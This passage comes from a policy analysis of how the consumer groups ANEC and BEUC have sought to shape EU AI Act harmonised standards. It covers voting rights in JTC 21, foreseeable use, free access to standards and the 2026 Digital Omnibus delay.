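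**One of the four Annex III organisations, SBS, represents small businesses.** If the EU gave all four a vote, SBS might oppose a consumer safeguard that was expensive for small companies to follow. But small companies also struggle to match multinationals in the committee, and SBS and ETUC jointly started JTC 21's work on inclusiveness in 2023. SBS might therefore support ANEC on how the committee works but oppose it on some of the standards' requirements. Giving a vote to ANEC alone would avoid this problem but be hard to justify to ETUC and ECOS.

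The strongest practical objection is probably that money may matter more than votes. An organisation with a vote would need an informed view on every draft that reached a ballot, and ANEC already lacks the staff to keep up with the drafting. One reply is that more experts could improve a text but could not stop the national bodies from approving it over ANEC's objections. Still, ANEC's own priorities in 2025 included more secure funding but not a vote, which fits the objection better than the reply.

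A vote in European standardisation would also give consumer groups no say over texts first drafted at international bodies. More than a third of the standards that JTC 21 was developing in late 2024 were highly similar to international ones, by Corporate Europe Observatory's count. ANEC says it cannot afford to take part systematically at ISO and IEC, where the first versions of such texts are written.

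**A vote could legitimise decisions that standards bodies should not take.** ANEC argues that the Commission must not delegate political decisions to standards bodies and that standards should not interpret fundamental rights. If ANEC voted on a standard that did interpret them, the Commission could cite the vote as proof that consumers had taken part in the decision. The best reply is that JTC 21 is writing the standards anyway, and that ANEC already works on them without endorsing every result. But an observer can file an unfavourable opinion and argue that the committee should not have decided the question, and ANEC would find that harder to argue if it had voted and lost.

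## What ANEC and BEUC want AI standards to cover and what they want left to law

ANEC and BEUC want standards to set out how companies should meet the AI Act's requirements, and legislators to decide what ethical values and fundamental rights mean. Within those limits, ANEC has asked for standards that cover a system's foreseeable uses, the risks throughout its life, accessibility, and the needs of children and other vulnerable consumers. When the standards ran late, both organisations opposed delaying the Act, but the EU delayed it.

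### The line between law and standards

ANEC and BEUC made this distinction in October 2021, in a joint chapter of BEUC's *Regulating AI to protect the consumer*. They wrote that harmonised standards must not "define or apply fundamental rights, legal or ethical principles". For example, a standard should not determine which biases the Act prohibits. In the earlier loan example, legislators would have to choose between equal approval rates and equal error rates. A standard could then specify how many applications to test and how to calculate the rates.

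The word "apply" makes this rule hard to follow, because even a purely technical bias test applies the right to non-discrimination to a set of data. ANEC was more precise in *The role of standards and standardisation processes in the EU's Artificial Intelligence*, a joint paper, probably from 2022, with the digital-rights group EDRi and the European Disability Forum. The paper accepts standards on technical performance, documentation and processes, but not standards that interpret fundamental rights or EU values. BEUC's *The limits of the AI Act and why consumers need better protection* (2022) is stricter and opposes using standards to define "when and how" AI systems must respect fundamental rights.

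By January 2024, ANEC and BEUC had softened their wording. They proposed that EU law bar harmonised standards from the "definition or legal interpretation" of ethical values and of rights in the EU Charter, but no longer mentioned applying those values and rights. They also proposed excluding religion, ideology and matters for employers and trade unions. Their model was DIN 820-1, in which Germany's standards body sets out its principles of standardisation.

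ANEC and BEUC wanted the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which already reviews the Commission's impact assessments, to check each law before the Commission proposed it. The Board would give an opinion on whether the field suited harmonised standards and whether the requirements were precise enough. The AI Act would probably have failed this check, since the two groups consider its wording on bias and transparency too vague. Legislators would then have had to write the definitions themselves. That would be more democratic, but a definition of bias that suits credit scoring might not suit a medical device, and legislators would find it hard to correct a bad definition.

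### The Micklitz study and the Standardisation Scrutiny Board

The 2024 proposal followed a legal study that ANEC and BEUC commissioned from Hans Micklitz, a professor at the European University Institute in Florence. In *The Role of Standards in Future EU Digital Policy Legislation* (2023), Micklitz questioned whether a method designed for physical products would work for digital ones. Consumers of physical products could also rely on EU laws on product liability (1985) and product safety (1992), but when the Commission extended the method to AI, the matching liability rules were still proposals.

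The method had failed badly at least once, even for physical products. Between 2001 and 2010 the company PIP sold hundreds of thousands of unapproved breast implants. According to Micklitz, the scandal showed that the EU had opened markets without making sure that anyone tested products properly or compensated the victims.

Micklitz nevertheless accepted that the EU had no viable alternative to standards and needed the AI industry's expertise to write them. The study therefore proposed reforming the system through a "Standardisation Governance Act", a title ANEC and BEUC adopted six months later. According to BEUC's *The role of standards in artificial intelligence (AI) and future EU digital*, this law would require standards work to include civil society and comply with fundamental rights from the outset.

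The study also criticised the final check on draft standards, for which the Commission used outside consultants selected by Ernst & Young. Micklitz objected that nobody had clearly described the consultants' tasks or disclosed their identities.

ANEC and BEUC wanted to replace the consultants with a new Standardisation Scrutiny Board inside the Commission. Lawyers, sociologists and specialists in accessibility and consumer issues would sit on it alongside technical experts. The Board would check each draft against the law and examine how the committee had written it. It could give a negative assessment solely because one company had too much influence on the discussion. It would take account of appeals by ANEC and the other Annex III organisations, and publish its reasons. The Commission would still make the final decision.

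ANEC and BEUC argued that the system was failing, citing a Commission report in which only 27.58% of the consultants' assessments between 2016 and 2020 were positive. But the figure also suggests that the consultants were strict, so it is a better argument for improving the drafting than for replacing them.

The Board would make less difference for AI than for other fields, because the Commission's AI Office already reviews the AI standards in place of consultants. The Board would mainly add the published reasons and the check on who had influenced the text. For that check, it would need to know who employs the experts, which JTC 21's online platform does not show.

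### Free access and international standards

ANEC and BEUC also asked for free access to every adopted harmonised standard. A consumer organisation could then buy a product that benefits from the presumption of conformity, test it against the standard and report it if it failed. Researchers and market surveillance authorities could make similar checks. The Court of Justice ruled in favour of disclosure two months later, and the Commission's October 2026 proposal would guarantee free access.

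They asked for free access to drafts during the public enquiry, because some national bodies charge people to read the text they are supposed to comment on. They also wanted the Commission to advertise these drafts on its consultation website.

The main objection to free access is that national standards bodies fund much of their work by selling standards. ANEC and BEUC acknowledged this but left it to the Commission and the national bodies to find another source of income.

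ANEC and BEUC also worried about texts from ISO and IEC. According to figures they cited, 721 of CENELEC's harmonised standards in 2023 were identical to IEC publications, 194 were based on them and 399 had no reference to them. About 70% therefore came wholly or partly from the IEC, where ANEC has no guaranteed seat. In their 2021 chapter, they also objected to the strong role that countries that do not share European values play in international AI standardisation.

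ANEC and BEUC asked that the Commission be able to require, in its standardisation request, that CEN and CENELEC draft a standard themselves. If ISO or IEC led the work instead, the Annex III organisations would automatically have a place in it. European bodies could still adopt an international standard after reviewing it and, if necessary, revising it.

These limits could make trade harder, because a company might have to follow one standard in Europe and another elsewhere. World Trade Organization rules favour international standards for this reason. The Commission can already reject an unsuitable international text without the new power, as it did with ISO/IEC 42001. But it did so only after experts had spent time on that text, whereas a condition in the request would settle the question at the start.

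### Foreseeable use

ANEC's oldest request about the content of AI rules is that they cover foreseeable use as well as the use the maker intended. ANEC (2020) made this request before the Commission had proposed the Act, arguing that intended use does not cover the potential effects of machine learning. In its July 2021 comments, ANEC added that a product should not cause harm in any reasonably foreseeable use, whether or not the maker intended that use.

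An invented toy shows the difference. A ride-on car has a camera and an AI system that brakes when someone is in the way. The maker intends it for children aged six and over, indoors and in good light. In 2021 ANEC listed several things that determine which uses are foreseeable, and each of them is relevant to the car:

- **Technical characteristics:** the cheap camera works poorly at dusk.
- **Human behaviour and physical characteristics:** a younger brother or sister may crawl in front of the car, and a crawling child looks different from a standing one.
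- **Other products:** a child may hang a bag over the camera or tow another toy.
- **Presentation:** the picture on the box shows the car in a garden.

Suppose a standard allows the brakes to fail to stop for at most 10 people in 1,000. The maker tests the car with standing children in good light, and the brakes miss 5 in 1,000, so the car passes. But suppose that in real homes, 200 of every 1,000 encounters involve a crawling child or poor light, and the brakes miss 10% of these. They would then miss 20 people in those 200 encounters and 4 in the other 800. The total of 24 is above the limit of 10, so the car would fail.

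The AI Act gives ANEC part of what it wanted. Article 9 requires providers to assess the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", so the maker of a high-risk toy could not ignore the crawling child. But the Act ties the quality of training data to the system's intended purpose, and even the duty to consider effects on people under 18 refers to that purpose. ANEC and BEUC accept that harmonised standards cannot add requirements to the law, so a standard cannot replace intended purpose with foreseeable use. Its drafters could still require tests of foreseeable misuse under Article 9.

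Foreseeable use is much harder to define for a general-purpose system. Micklitz gave the example of ChatGPT, which people might use in place of a financial adviser, doctor, lawyer or teacher. The technical experts interviewed for the study doubted that it made sense to define such "use cases" at all. Micklitz also warned that a standard list of uses could make people who used a system in other ways seem deviant. ANEC's idea therefore works best for products with a narrow function, like the toy's brakes.

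Many consumer products fall outside the high-risk standards. *Joint Open Letter AI Omnibus Annex I* (2026), which ANEC and BEUC signed, quotes a recital of the EU's Toy Safety Regulation under which a toy is high-risk if its AI is a safety component that requires third-party assessment. The brakes on a toy car could qualify, but a doll that only chats probably would not. In 2021, BEUC asked for the Act to regulate connected toys and virtual assistants even when they were not high-risk.

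### ANEC's other priorities for the standards

In its 2025 factsheet *How can standards help consumers trust AI?*, ANEC asked for standards that address risks throughout an AI system's life. For the ride-on car, this would mean repeating the braking tests after a software update. ANEC had already pointed out in 2021 that information given to a buyer helps little if the product's behaviour later changes.

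ANEC also wants requirements to be clear and measurable, so that two people testing the same system would reach the same result. It admitted in 2021 that this could be particularly difficult for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment. Writing a standard test for fair treatment is much harder than setting a stopping distance for a toy.

ANEC, EDRi and the European Disability Forum asked for accessibility through "universal design", which means designing a product from the start for as many people as possible. A car that warns people with a sound, for instance, could also flash a light for a deaf child. ANEC's work on household appliances is a precedent for such a requirement.

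ANEC wrote in 2021 that everyone can be vulnerable at some point, including when they face a "black box" system they cannot understand. It does not treat vulnerability as a feature of fixed groups. It also asked for built-in ways for people to complain about an AI system and get a solution.

In its 2021 paper, BEUC called for outside assessors to examine every high-risk system, because a company that assesses its own product also wants to sell it quickly. The final Act still lets most providers of stand-alone high-risk systems do their own assessments, so a vague standard would leave them a great deal of discretion.

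### The task force and the checklist

The members of ANEC's 2025 AI task force came from Austria, Germany, Cyprus, Bulgaria, the Netherlands, Greece, Spain and Italy. At their first meeting, in Brussels, they received training on AI standardisation and met officials from the AI Office and staff from CEN and CENELEC. Their job was to follow and contribute to JTC 21's work at national and European level.

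On 3 October 2025 ANEC also held a training session for civil society on fundamental rights and the AI standards. According to ANEC's *Ongoing and past projects*, the project included a fundamental rights checklist that groups could use when commenting on drafts at the public enquiry. The enquiry on EN 18286 opened four weeks after the session.

In 2021 ANEC did not want standards to apply fundamental rights at all, but by 2025 it was using the checklist to help others assess whether the standards complied with those rights. ANEC does not seem to have published the checklist or any comments it filed on the 2026 drafts, so outsiders cannot tell which changes it asked for or whether JTC 21 accepted them.

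### The dispute over delaying the Act

The AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. By autumn 2025 the standards were clearly going to be late, and the Commission was considering delaying those duties as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital law.

ANEC (2025) opposed this in its reply to the Commission's call for evidence. It argued that standards are voluntary, so companies can obey the law without them. It also said that the risks to consumers already existed, and that a delay would show that slow technical work could hold up regulation. ANEC accepted that the subject was complex but also blamed the late standards on "obfuscation", a poor understanding of what they had to contain, and inefficient management.

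BEUC's *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) was more direct, saying that the companies asking for a delay were mainly to blame for the late standards. Its source was a July 2025 open letter that BEUC itself had signed, which Agence Europe reported at the time in *EDRi, BEUC and over 40 associations urge European Commission not to simplify*. Neither ANEC nor BEUC named a company or a draft that the company had held up. The delay also had other causes, such as the Commission's decision to issue its first request before the Act was final.

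Supporters of the delay argued that companies needed time to put the standards into practice. The industry group EAIF said in its *Digital Omnibus Simplification Package* (2025) that this would take at least 12 months, which start-ups and small firms would not have even if the standards appeared in early 2026. It asked for a delay of 12 to 24 months. The technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE also called for a pause and, in its *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026), for the EU to regulate AI in products such as machinery and radio equipment through the existing laws for those sectors.

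*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) gives a further reason. The standards were late, but so were the national arrangements for supervising the Act and assessing conformity, and these delays burdened companies more than expected. ANEC's argument that standards are voluntary does not address this point.

ANEC was right that the law can apply without standards, but it had also complained that the Act was too vague. Without a standard, a small company that does not know what counts as bias would have trouble complying, while a large one could pay lawyers to work out an answer. The case for some delay was therefore strongest for small firms, though the consumers exposed to their systems would also wait longer for protection.

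The Commission had proposed that the high-risk duties begin six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, with final deadlines in December 2027 and August 2028. BEUC wanted to keep the original date. If there had to be an extension, BEUC wanted it to be unconditional, strictly limited in time and non-renewable.

The European Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), and the Council of the EU gave its final approval on 29 June. The law took effect on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties would have applied, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

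| Issue | What BEUC wanted | What the EU adopted |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties | No delay, or a fixed and limited one | Fixed delay to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products |
| Marking AI-generated content | No delay | Deadline of 2 December 2026 |
| Registering systems that providers exempt from the high-risk rules | Keep the duty | Duty kept, with less information required |
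| Lighter rules for mid-sized companies | Reject | Adopted |
| Using sensitive personal data to detect bias | Reject or strictly limit | Allowed, with safeguards that BEUC considers too weak |
| Toys and medical devices | Keep under the Act | Kept, but the Commission can limit the Act where sector laws have similar AI rules |
| Machinery | Keep under the Act | Exempt from the Act's direct application |

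BEUC had campaigned hard on toys. After a March vote in Parliament, BEUC (2026) warned that the EU might exclude toys, smartwatches and medical devices from the highest standards. In *Preserving the scope of the AI Act* (2026), it argued that removing toys from the high-risk class would leave a gap in child protection. In *AI Omnibus risks creating dangerous regulatory loopholes and weakening consumer protection* (2026), it welcomed the result on toys and medical devices but feared that the Commission's new power to limit the Act could lead to more deregulation. The Commission can still add health and safety requirements for AI in machinery under the separate machinery law.

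BEUC got the certainty it had asked for but also the longest delay on offer, because the fixed dates are the same as the Commission's final deadlines. Even this delay may be too short for companies. If EAIF is right that they need 12 months, the standards for stand-alone systems had to be ready by 2 December 2026, and by then EN 18286 was the only one known to have been cited. Industry may well ask for another extension, which BEUC hoped to rule out.
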